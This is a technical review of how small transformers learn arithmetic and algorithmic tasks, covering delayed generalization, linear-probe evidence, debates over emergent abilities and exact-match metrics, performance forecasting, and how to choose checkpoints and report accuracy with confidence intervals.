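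In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. How quickly exact match on new integers rose after that depended on the number of different integers in the training set. In base 8, a model trained on 50,000 integers passed 90% exact match on new integers after 2,000 steps. A model trained on 1,000 integers from the same range was at 44% after 40,000 steps and still below 90% after 60,000.

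The long delay therefore came from having too few examples. This agrees with Power and colleagues, who found that generalization took much longer when they trained on a smaller fraction of the data. Varma and colleagues explained this in 2023 by proposing that, once the training set is large enough, a network that computes the rule can reach a low loss with smaller weights than one that memorizes the examples. For arithmetic, a shortage of examples is usually easy to fix because a computer can generate more training problems.

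The number of examples needed also depended on how far a carry can travel. To compute 3n + 1, each digit is multiplied by 3 and added to the incoming carry, which is 1 for the units digit. Dividing the result by the base gives a remainder, which is the output digit, and a quotient, which is the carry to the next digit. In base 8, a 5 passes on 1 if it receives a carry of 0, and 2 if it receives 1 or 2. A row of digits whose outgoing carry depends on the incoming one can let the units digit affect the leading digit of the answer. In base 6, the carry a digit passes on never depends on the one it receives. A 5, for example, always passes on 2.

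This is true of every base divisible by 3. Before training the models, Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted that these bases would need fewer examples. Bases 6, 12 and 24 needed about 400 to 2,000 integers to reach 90%, while bases 2, 8 and 16 needed about 5,100 to 7,500. Input length doesn't explain this, since numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8.

The delay might occur because the encoder, which reads the input, is slow to form the arithmetic structure that the answer needs. Alternatively, the encoder might form this structure early, but the decoder, which writes the answer, might take a long time to learn how to read it out.

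An April 2026 version of the study favoured the second explanation, partly because of results from linear probes. Within 2,000 steps, probes could recover the remainder of n after division by 2, 4 or 8 from the encoder's activations with over 99% accuracy, long before the model could answer reliably. But in base 8 these remainders depend only on the last digit of the input, which the encoder receives directly. The later version of the study checked what a probe could recover without any learning in the encoder:

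| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | Remainder of n after division by 16 | Leading digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| From the input digits alone | 100 | 60.7 |
| From an encoder with random weights | 100 | 85.2 |
| From the trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100 | 93.9 |
| From the trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100 | 99.5 |

The remainder can be read perfectly from an untrained encoder, so being able to read it from a trained one is not evidence of learning. The leading digit of the answer is more informative because it depends on several input digits. The trained encoder does better than an untrained one on this digit and keeps improving for a long time, but most of the 93.9% at step 2,000 would have been reached without training.

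Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested whether the encoder's activations were useful to a decoder. The encoder came from a base-8 model that had trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 integers. With this encoder's weights fixed, a new decoder trained on 1,000 integers reached 96% exact match. The same kind of decoder reached only 27% on a fixed encoder with random weights, and a whole model trained from scratch reached 37%. With 50,000 training integers, the model trained from scratch reached 99% before the decoders on either fixed encoder did. What the encoder learned during the delay could therefore make up for a shortage of examples.

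If the encoder had formed the necessary structure early, a new decoder should also do well on an early checkpoint. It did not. After 1,000 steps of training, new decoders got the following results:

| Encoder taken from step | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a new decoder (%) | 30.3 | 32.8 | 59.6 | 82.1 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

The original model began to generalize at around step 44,000, and its encoder kept getting more useful long after that. This is evidence against the idea that only the decoder was slow to learn. But it comes from a single training run, and all the decoders used the same learning rate. A decoder with different settings might have performed better with the early encoders.

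Mistakes can also show what a model has learned. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained models on a harder task that combines many Collatz steps into one. Exact match rose by several percentage points at a time, whenever a model learned to handle a new class of inputs. Charton and Narayanan found that the models' errors followed from mathematical properties of the sequence, and concluded that even the weaker models had learned more than their accuracy suggested. The hardest part for the models was working out how many times to repeat the two operations, not doing the arithmetic. This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't depend on a probe.

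### Learning while the loss is flat

A shortage of examples can't explain every flat stretch. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, showed their models each training example at most once, so there was no stage at which the models had memorized the data and still failed on new problems. They trained transformers on ten tasks:

- binary addition and multiplication
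- "majority of majorities", which splits a string of bits into four groups, finds the majority bit of each and then takes the majority of those
- finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum (maximum subarray)
- choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible
- five graph problems: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest path, topological sorting and minimum spanning tree

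The researchers did 18,544 training runs with different model sizes, amounts of data and other settings, and took the lowest validation loss at each level of computing power. On six of the ten tasks, this loss changed little over a wide range of computing power and then fell steeply. For addition, it was roughly constant before dropping almost to zero. For multiplication and breadth-first search, it declined slowly before the steep fall. Individual training runs showed the same pattern.

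Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because a model needs several intermediate results on these tasks before any of them helps. In binary addition, for example, each bit of the sum depends on three bits, one from each number and the carry, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. At the higher places, the carry is 1 almost half the time. A model that has any two of these three bits but not the other can do no better than guess, at a loss of about 0.693 nats. A model could therefore learn to compute the carry perfectly without any visible change in the loss.

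To look for such hidden progress, they trained linear probes to recover values that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition or the queue of points still to explore in breadth-first search. They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer, using 10,000 new examples, and compared the results with those from probes on networks with random weights. Some of these values, which the researchers call "quiet features", became readable while the loss was still flat. On the addition, multiplication and maximum subarray tasks, quiet features appeared first at the early positions. Other values, such as the largest sum ending at the current number in maximum subarray, became readable only when the loss fell.

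The researchers then tested whether the models used the quiet features. A linear probe computes w · x + b from an activation x, and a result of 0 means that it considers both values of the bit equally likely. They replaced each activation with the nearest one that gives this result:

x* = x − [(w · x + b) / ‖w‖²] w.

The table shows how much accuracy changed compared with removing a random direction instead.

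| Task (input size) | What was removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (16, 32 and 64 bits) | Carry | −41.2, −50.4, −75.1 |
| Addition (16, 32 and 64 bits) | Next bit of the first number | 0.0, −92.7, −6.4 |
| Multiplication (16 bits) | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication (16 bits) | Next bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Breadth-first search (11 points) | Queue | −43.6 |
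| Maximum subarray (64 numbers) | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

The corresponding losses appear in an earlier preprint, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), and some seem too small to matter. Removing the carry in 64-bit addition raised the loss to only 0.046 nats per token. The ln 2 argument, applied to single tokens, implies that at most 6.7% of tokens can be wrong at that loss. A 75-point fall in accuracy is possible only because one wrong bit makes the whole answer wrong.

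These experiments support the claim that trained models rely on the carry, but the evidence for hidden progress during the flat period is weaker. The removal experiments used addition models that had already solved the task, with a loss below 10⁻⁹ nats, so they don't show what a model was learning before its loss fell. Many quiet features also became harder to read again after the loss fell, although they remained easier to read than in a random network. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to a different representation. If so, the early representation may not have made the later success possible.

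A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In 16-bit addition and multiplication, removing the next bit of the first number had almost no effect. The models may not have used that copy of the bit, or may have had another copy elsewhere.

Another problem is that a linear probe can compute the carry from the input. If the lowest place is place 0, the carry into place i is 1 exactly when the lower i bits of the two numbers, read as whole numbers, add up to at least 2^i. A linear probe can check this by comparing a weighted sum of the input bits with a threshold. A network that had only learned to copy the input bits to the right position could therefore appear to have computed the carry. The comparison with random networks doesn't rule this out, since a random network hasn't learned to copy anything. Removing the probe's direction would also damage the copied bits, so a fall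 in accuracy wouldn't show that the network had computed the carry.

Copying the bits to where the model uses them would still be progress that the loss doesn't show, but less progress than learning to carry. Comparing the probes with ones trained directly on the input bits, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez did for Collatz, would help distinguish copying from carrying. To test whether the early features cause the later improvement, researchers could remove them throughout the flat period and see whether the loss takes longer to fall.

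## Are sudden jumps in exact match real or produced by the metric?

The metric produces some jumps, but others also appear in the loss on the task itself. As language models get larger, exact match on a task can stay near zero and then rise steeply even while the loss falls smoothly, because a model rarely gets a whole answer right until it gets nearly every digit right. In small models trained on addition, the model size at which a jump appears can depend on the random seed.

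### A smooth curve with a flat start

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and it could not be predicted from the trend among the smaller ones. Addition was an early example. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 suddenly became able to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.

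Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such a jump doesn't require any sudden change in the models. Their first premise is that loss falls smoothly as models grow, for example as a power of the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

Their second premise is that exact match requires all n tokens to be correct. If errors are independent, the probability of an exact match is qⁿ = exp(−nL), where q = exp(−L) is the probability that a single token is correct. The expected edit distance is roughly the expected number of wrong tokens, n(1 − exp(−L)), which falls steadily from the start as L decreases.

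The table shows the results of these formulas for 8-digit answers, assuming that the smallest model has a loss of 1 nat per digit and that the loss halves each time model size quadruples (α = −0.5).

| Model size | 1× | 4× | 16× | 64× | 256× | 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per digit (nats) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Digit accuracy | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
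| Wrong digits per answer | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Exact match | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |

With 100 test problems, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. A researcher who tested only the 1× and 64× models would see exact match rise from 0% to about 37%, although the improvement between them was gradual.

Under these assumptions, requiring n correct digits shifts the curve to the right by a factor of n^(−1/α) in model size but doesn't change its shape when size is on a logarithmic scale. For eight digits the factor is 64, so exact match rises through 37%, 61% and 78% starting at 64×, while accuracy on a single digit rises through the same values starting at 1×. The jump looks sudden because the shift puts the flat start of the curve within the range of sizes that researchers test.

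Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. This matters little for sampled answers to a single problem, because the chain rule gives exp(−nL) without assuming independence.

### The tests on GPT-3

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the metric produces the jumps, using the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact match rose sharply with model size. Scoring the same outputs by edit distance showed gradual improvement instead.

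They also generated more test problems, because a test set of 100 is too small to measure an accuracy of 0.1%. On the larger sets, even the smallest models solved more problems than chance would explain. Exact match fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

These results fit the argument, but they come from only four models. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a sudden change between those two could look gradual on the plot. Edit distance also sums errors over all the digits, so it can improve in small steps even if a model learns each digit position abruptly.

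The other evidence comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a list of claimed emergent abilities that another researcher had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the correct option is the most probable. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those metrics overall. But BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and jumps were rare under the other metrics.

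"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that created a jump on purpose. Networks of different sizes were trained to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images with an error below a fixed threshold jumped. This shows that a metric can produce a jump where there was none, but not that every jump arises this way. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

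### What the critics accept and what they dispute

Jason Wei, who helped popularize the term "emergent", accepts in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some jumps disappear under other metrics, but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is little use. Wei thinks a smoother measure becomes valuable if it lets researchers predict exact match in larger models, but had seen no substantial evidence at the time of writing that it could.

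Wei also gives a counterexample to the claim that jumps disappear under continuous metrics. On a task that involves writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the cross-entropy loss itself bends sharply as models grow. Alex Tamkin, then at the AI company Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that researchers have reported jumps under continuous metrics and in tasks with only one step. Raising token accuracy to a power can't explain those jumps.

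In the same article, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Koyejo said in the article that "the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for". But the GPT-3 tests only found a smooth curve for large models that already existed, which is easier than forecasting their scores before anyone trains them.

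Boaz Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares exact match to clearing a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump height may increase steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the height gets close to one metre. Barak notes that many real tasks require every step in a series to succeed, so success on the whole task rises as steeply as exact match does. He therefore doesn't conclude that emergent abilities are all a mirage.

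To forecast this rise, a researcher would need to know the steps, and often nobody knows them until a model has solved the task. Barak therefore argues that even if we could forecast a model's loss precisely, we might not be able to predict which new tasks it will solve. This is less of a problem in arithmetic, where we know the steps of standard methods, although a model may not follow them.

The disagreement is partly about what "real" means. A rise in exact match from 0% to 37% is useful to someone who needs exact products, regardless of how the loss changed, but it is poor evidence that the model suddenly acquired a new mechanism.

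### Sampling until an answer is right

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to forecast task performance directly. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a problem until r of them are correct, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. They allowed up to around 100,000 samples per problem, so they could detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000.

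The estimates are too high on average for difficult problems. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000 and sampling stops at the first correct answer, the estimate 1/K averages about 9 in 10,000, because a few early successes give very large values. Stopping at the second correct answer reduces the average estimate to about 2 in 10,000.

If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate as models grow, the success rate should be

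P(N) = exp(−cN^(−α)),

with α now positive. Taking logarithms twice gives ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N, which is a straight line when plotted against ln N. Hu and colleagues fitted such lines to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and extrapolated to 2.4 billion. For their most accurate forecasts, they fitted each problem separately and used the loss on the reference answer to help with problems that small models almost never solved.

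| Task | Forecast for the 2.4-billion model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper emphasizes the first forecast, which was off by only 0.05% of the measured value, but the last was off by 19%. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for fitting. Still, the results show that models that score zero on the conventional metric can contain enough information for a useful forecast.

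Not every task followed the straight line. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, performance improved faster and faster compared with the formula. Hu and colleagues prove that a series of steps can't explain this if each step follows the formula. With several steps,

−ln P = c₁N^(−α₁) + c₂N^(−α₂) + …

As N grows, the terms for quickly improving steps shrink first and the slowest step dominates, so progress slows compared with a straight line. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it had more adjustable parameters, and they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

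### Does a particular loss mark the start?

Pretraining loss, the average loss on the general text a language model learns from, can predict the model's test performance better than its size does. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on 12 tests, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

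On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it improved. Two of these were the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems where the model writes out its working and its answers are scored by exact match. The other two were the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval.

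To check whether the metric caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The threshold remained under both measures. They didn't report this check for GSM8K, so the metric may still be the cause of the threshold in exact match on arithmetic word problems.

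Their analysis also weakens the earlier finding by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that LaMDA's jumps on BIG-bench multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain of a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of 25% gets a better score, 0.75, although neither has any information about the answer. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, but it was still no better than 0.75.

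*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar thresholds in small models trained on artificial sequences. The ability to continue a sequence after recalling it appeared at almost the same loss in models of different sizes, except for the smallest model on one measure.

A loss threshold measured on one set of training data can't be applied to another, because the loss depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the correspondence between loss and ability holds across model designs and even tokenizers, as long as the training data stay the same. A threshold is only useful for forecasting once some model has crossed it, because models with higher loss show no sign of where it lies.

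### Where the forecast loses information

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. They used five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result followed the computing power used in training.

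On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct option by the total for all the available options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to a right-or-wrong score weakened the correlation further.

Information is lost because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct option has a probability of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly with the same loss. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these variations don't cancel out over many questions, since a shift between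 two wrong options affects the score only if one of them is close in probability to the correct option.

The study covers only multiple-choice questions, but greedy decoding makes a similar choice among ten digits at every place. Forecasting greedy exact match therefore requires predicting the probability of the most likely wrong digit at each place. For sampled answers, the loss on each problem's answer is enough to forecast exact match, which may be one reason Hu and colleagues' forecasts worked as well as they did.

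More recent methods try to replace the average loss with more informative predictors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions the common assumption that average validation loss is enough to predict accuracy on every task. It trains a network to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues that pretraining loss can stop being informative about a task long before training ends, so it uses task-specific measures instead. It tests forecasts for a model at 1.4 million training steps using only checkpoints from the first 80,000.

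*Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) addresses cases where all the small models score near zero. The method gives these models hints and measures how accuracy depends on hint strength and model size. It then forecasts a larger model's accuracy without hints. Across the model families and benchmarks tested, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard forecast from accuracy alone. This answers Tianshi Li's objection much better than a smooth curve drawn after the results are known, although half of the forecasts were still off by more than 4.3 points.

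### Low loss with 0 out of 200

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tracked loss and exact match in small language models trained on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic covered single operations and some two-step problems, including multiplication followed by addition. The 200 test problems used an order the models had never seen, addition followed by multiplication, such as (7 + 45) × 3. The models wrote out both steps before the final answer.

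The table shows four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model. The losses are medians over eight test problems.

| Training step | 1,510 | 2,114 | 2,718 | 4,530 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved out of 200 | 0 | 17 | 89 | 174 |
| Median loss | 0.342 | 0.101 | 0.0067 | 0.00055 |

Lee and colleagues chose these checkpoints by exact match because the loss approaches a "digit-guessing floor" while the model still gets every problem wrong. This could happen if the model learns the layout of the answers but no arithmetic. For the example above, the correct output is `STEP_1: 52 | STEP_2: 156 | FINAL: 156`, which has 37 characters. Suppose each character is a token, and the model is certain of the layout and can copy the last number from the previous step, but has to guess the other five digits. Its average loss is 5 × 2.303 / 37, or 0.31 nats per token, and it has a 1 in 100,000 chance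 of getting the whole output right.

At step 2,718, the median loss was about a fiftieth of its value at the first checkpoint, but the model still got more than half of the problems wrong. A median over eight problems is a rough measure, and it doesn't depend on how large the losses are on the hardest ones.

Even while exact match was zero, the loss could be used to predict the effects of removing training data. Lee and colleagues calculated its gradients through 100 further training steps to estimate how removing each block of data would change the loss on the test problems. To check the estimates, they retrained the model without 1% of the blocks, using 48 different selections. Starting from the checkpoint that scored 0 out of 200 on exact match, the median rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.991. The corresponding correlation for an 86-million-parameter model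 was 0.61.

So the data affected the loss in a predictable way before the effect showed up in exact match. But the most influential training examples included ones in the same format as the test, and learning the format also lowers the loss, so the effect on loss doesn't prove that the model was already learning to calculate.

Format had a large effect on exact match even in fully trained models. Lee and colleagues tested their arithmetic models on 783 problems from public benchmarks, all within the range of numbers seen in training. The models got up to 99% right when the problems used arithmetic symbols or simple verbal instructions, but no more than 2% when the same problems were in ordinary English. When asked for only the final answer, they scored 0% because they wrote out the steps anyway. A score of zero can therefore mean that a model can't interpret the question or doesn't answer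 in the required form, and a jump can mean that it has learned to do one or the other.

### The same size with a different seed

Most plots of performance against model size show one training run at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models at each size, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written lowest digit first and extra symbols marking matching places. The test used 40-digit numbers.

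At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that got most of the long sums right and one that got nearly all of them wrong. The share of successful runs increased gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered failed ones.

Suppose successful runs score 90% and the rest score 0%. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% as models get larger, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score goes from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size may see a jump at almost any size in this range, depending on the seeds.

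To test whether exact match had created the two groups, the researchers also used a continuous measure. They took the largest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test problems:

error = (1/M) × [the sum over M problems of the largest token loss].

This measure uses only the worst token, because an average over the tokens would have hidden the rare wrong digits. The runs still fell into two groups. This is evidence that the metric does not produce every jump, since the difference between the runs did not depend on a right-or-wrong score. However, a model with one bad digit and a model with many can get the same score under this measure.

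The distribution itself also changed abruptly once. Models with two layers rarely succeeded, and highly successful runs appeared when the researchers added a third layer. They interpret this as reaching the minimum capacity needed for the task. Many runs above that minimum still failed, so a single failed run doesn't show that a model is too small.

In a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy fell over part of the range of model widths, then rose again at larger widths. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, though the successful runs kept getting better as the models got wider.

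The same pattern appeared in a pretrained language model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and 10% MMLU questions. One group of runs scored near zero because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the MMLU questions also fell into separate groups across runs, but the overall training loss had a single, smooth peak, so the split wasn't visible from the training loss alone.

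All the addition results are for numbers longer than those in training, where seeds tend to differ most. These results don't show that runs split in the same way on problems of the lengths seen in training.

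## How should a checkpoint be chosen and its accuracy reported?

When the goal is fully correct answers, the safest approach is to train for a fixed time, save checkpoints along the way, and pick the one with the highest exact match on validation problems. The loss helps explain why one checkpoint scores higher than another. The published score should come from new problems and include a confidence interval.

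Many researchers pick the checkpoint with the lowest loss instead. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), for example, averages the loss over all tokens in up to 512 batches of validation text and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average. This makes sense for ordinary text, which has no single right continuation, but in arithmetic it can pick a checkpoint that isn't the most accurate.

### Two checkpoints of an addition model

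Suppose a model adds two whole numbers and writes an eight-digit answer, with zeros in front if necessary. The validation set has 300 problems with three-digit numbers and 700 with seven-digit numbers. Each problem takes 24 tokens: two operands padded to seven digits, a plus sign, an equals sign and the answer. Two checkpoints get these (invented) results:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
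| Loss per token, all 24 tokens | 1.154 | 1.176 |
| Loss per token, 8 answer digits | 0.072 | 0.139 |
| Digit accuracy | 93.9% | 90.0% |
| Exact match, greedy | 51.0% | 80.0% |

A has the lower loss and the higher digit accuracy, but B solves far more problems.

**Loss on answer tokens** takes no extra computation to measure, because the program already computes the loss on every token. The random operands add 27.1 nats per problem for both checkpoints. Leaving them out makes A's lead look larger, so the operands didn't cause the misleading ranking. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) describes a useful check for comparing losses from two training programs. Before training starts, both programs must report the same loss for the same weights.

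To report the loss at each position, the program only has to keep eight averages instead of one. A's entire loss is at c₄, the ten-thousands digit, where it averages 0.575 nats. B's loss is 0.277 nats at each of the four places from c₃ to c₆. On their own, these losses would suggest that A has one digit left to learn and B has four.

**Distribution of answer loss.** For this, the program stores one number per problem:

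| Answer loss (nats) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 5.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems, checkpoint A | 300 | 210 | 490 | 0 |
| Problems, checkpoint B | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Checkpoint A's predictions are uncertain for one digit in every seven-digit problem. Checkpoint B has completely solved 800 problems and is far from solving the other 200. Greedy decoding correctly answers every problem whose answer loss is below ln 2, so A solves at least 510 problems and B at least 800. These lower bounds reverse the ranking by validation loss, and they can be computed without generating any answers.

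Generating answers to measure exact match is slower than computing the losses, because the model writes the eight digits one after another, while a single pass gives all eight losses. Under greedy decoding, the program can also compute exact match from that single pass, as long as the pass covers the token that ends the answer. Generating answers is still worthwhile because it tests the software people will use, and it is necessary if the model samples its answers or writes out working first.

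Grouping scores by problem length and number of carries doesn't require running the model again, but the problem generator has to record these properties and produce enough problems in each group.

| Problems | Number | Exact match, A | Exact match, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers | 300 | 100% | 100% |
| Seven-digit numbers, up to 4 carries | 500 | 30% | 100% |
| Seven-digit numbers, 5 or more carries | 200 | 30% | 0% |

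A hasn't learned c₄, which affects all long sums, while B fails only when there are many carries. Each of B's wrong answers has four wrong digits, so its loss and digit accuracy look worse even though B gets fewer answers wrong than A.

Grouping by length alone would have hidden this, and longer sums also tend to have more carries. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) avoids a similar problem by using the same set of expression structures at every number length, so a drop in accuracy on longer numbers can't come from a different mix of expressions.

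B is the better choice when a user needs one answer per problem. But if the model can generate ten answers per problem and a program can check them, A solves 99.7% of problems and B only 80.8%. On its hard problems, B gives the correct digit a probability of 0.25 at each of four positions, so a sampled answer is right only 0.4% of the time. The score used to choose a checkpoint should therefore match how people will use the model.

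### Choosing afterwards, or stopping early

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared selection by loss with selection by the final metric. They trained classifiers on 26 sets of tabular data and two sets of images, then measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in the run:

gap = (best test score − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score.

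If the two addition checkpoints had the same scores on a test set, choosing A would mean a gap of 36%.

When training ran to the end, choosing a checkpoint by the metric often gave gaps as small as choosing by loss, or smaller. But when training stopped after 20 passes through the data without improvement in the chosen criterion, the metric could give larger gaps, possibly because accuracy changes in steps and can stay the same while the loss is still falling. Exact match is even more likely to stay flat, since it can remain at zero for much of training. None of these experiments involved arithmetic, but their results are consistent with the evidence from Csordás and colleagues that early stopping can end a run before the answers improve.

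Choosing the best of many checkpoints also inflates its score. If 50 checkpoints all had a true exact match of 50% and made independent errors, the best would score about 53.6% on 1,000 problems by luck. Checkpoints from one run share many errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh problems removes it, and for arithmetic a computer can generate these in seconds.

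### How precise is the score?

If a model solves a share p of N independent problems, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true exact match is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

With 1,000 problems, the interval for accuracy is 47.9% to 54.1% for A and 77.5% to 82.5% for B. Comparing the checkpoints problem by problem is better, since both answered the same problems. B solved 350 problems that A missed, and A solved 60 that B missed, so B leads by 29 percentage points, with an interval of about 25.5 to 32.5.

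The formula breaks down when a model makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. Suppose the true failure rate is f. The chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − f)ᴺ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ᴺ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

| Problems, all solved | 32 | 200 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the failure rate | 8.9% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

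A model that solves all 1,000 test problems could still get 30 in every 10,000 wrong. One failure in N problems raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/N to about 4.7/N. The larger arithmetic model of Lee and colleagues solved all 200 of its test problems by a third of the way through training, but its failure rate could still have been as high as 1.5%.

These limits are valid only if the trials are independent. A thousand eight-digit answers count as 1,000 trials, not 8,000, because errors within an answer can have a common cause. The limits also apply only to problems drawn in the same way as the test set, so they don't replace separate tests of rare or longer problems.

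Random seeds add uncertainty that this interval leaves out. Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, trained transformers to work out where the holes are in a sheet of paper after a series of folds and a punch. On larger sheets with more folds than in training, exact match was 1.8% ± 0.8 for a model with rotary position encodings and 2.2% ± 0.9 for one that also learned to predict the intermediate states of the sheet. These 95% intervals come from repeatedly resampling 1,000 test problems with one seed per model, so they leave out variation between seeds. Even so, they overlap so much that the test doesn't show an improvement. For another comparison, which increased only the number of folds, Gokul and Meher judged their three seeds too few and estimated that they would need five.

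### Scoring nodes and whole graphs

On graph algorithms, partial and full correctness can differ widely, because one answer can have over a thousand parts. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) collects 30 textbook algorithms and represents their inputs as graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. It scores models with micro-F1, which pools the individual outputs. Most of its tests have 32 inputs of 64 nodes each, which gives 2,048 node predictions but only 32 whole answers. Even if all 32 answers were correct, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of wrong answers would be 8.9%.

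*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to graphs of 1,600 nodes and reported both node accuracy and graph accuracy, which counts a graph as correct only if every node is right. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting node. For each other node, the model has to predict the node from which the search reached it. The table shows the results for a Pointer Graph Network, a neural network designed for graphs, trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes.

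| Nodes | 16 | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node accuracy (%) | 100 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Graph accuracy (%) | 100 | 88.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Graph accuracy predicted by qⁿ (%) | 100 | 85 | 45 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

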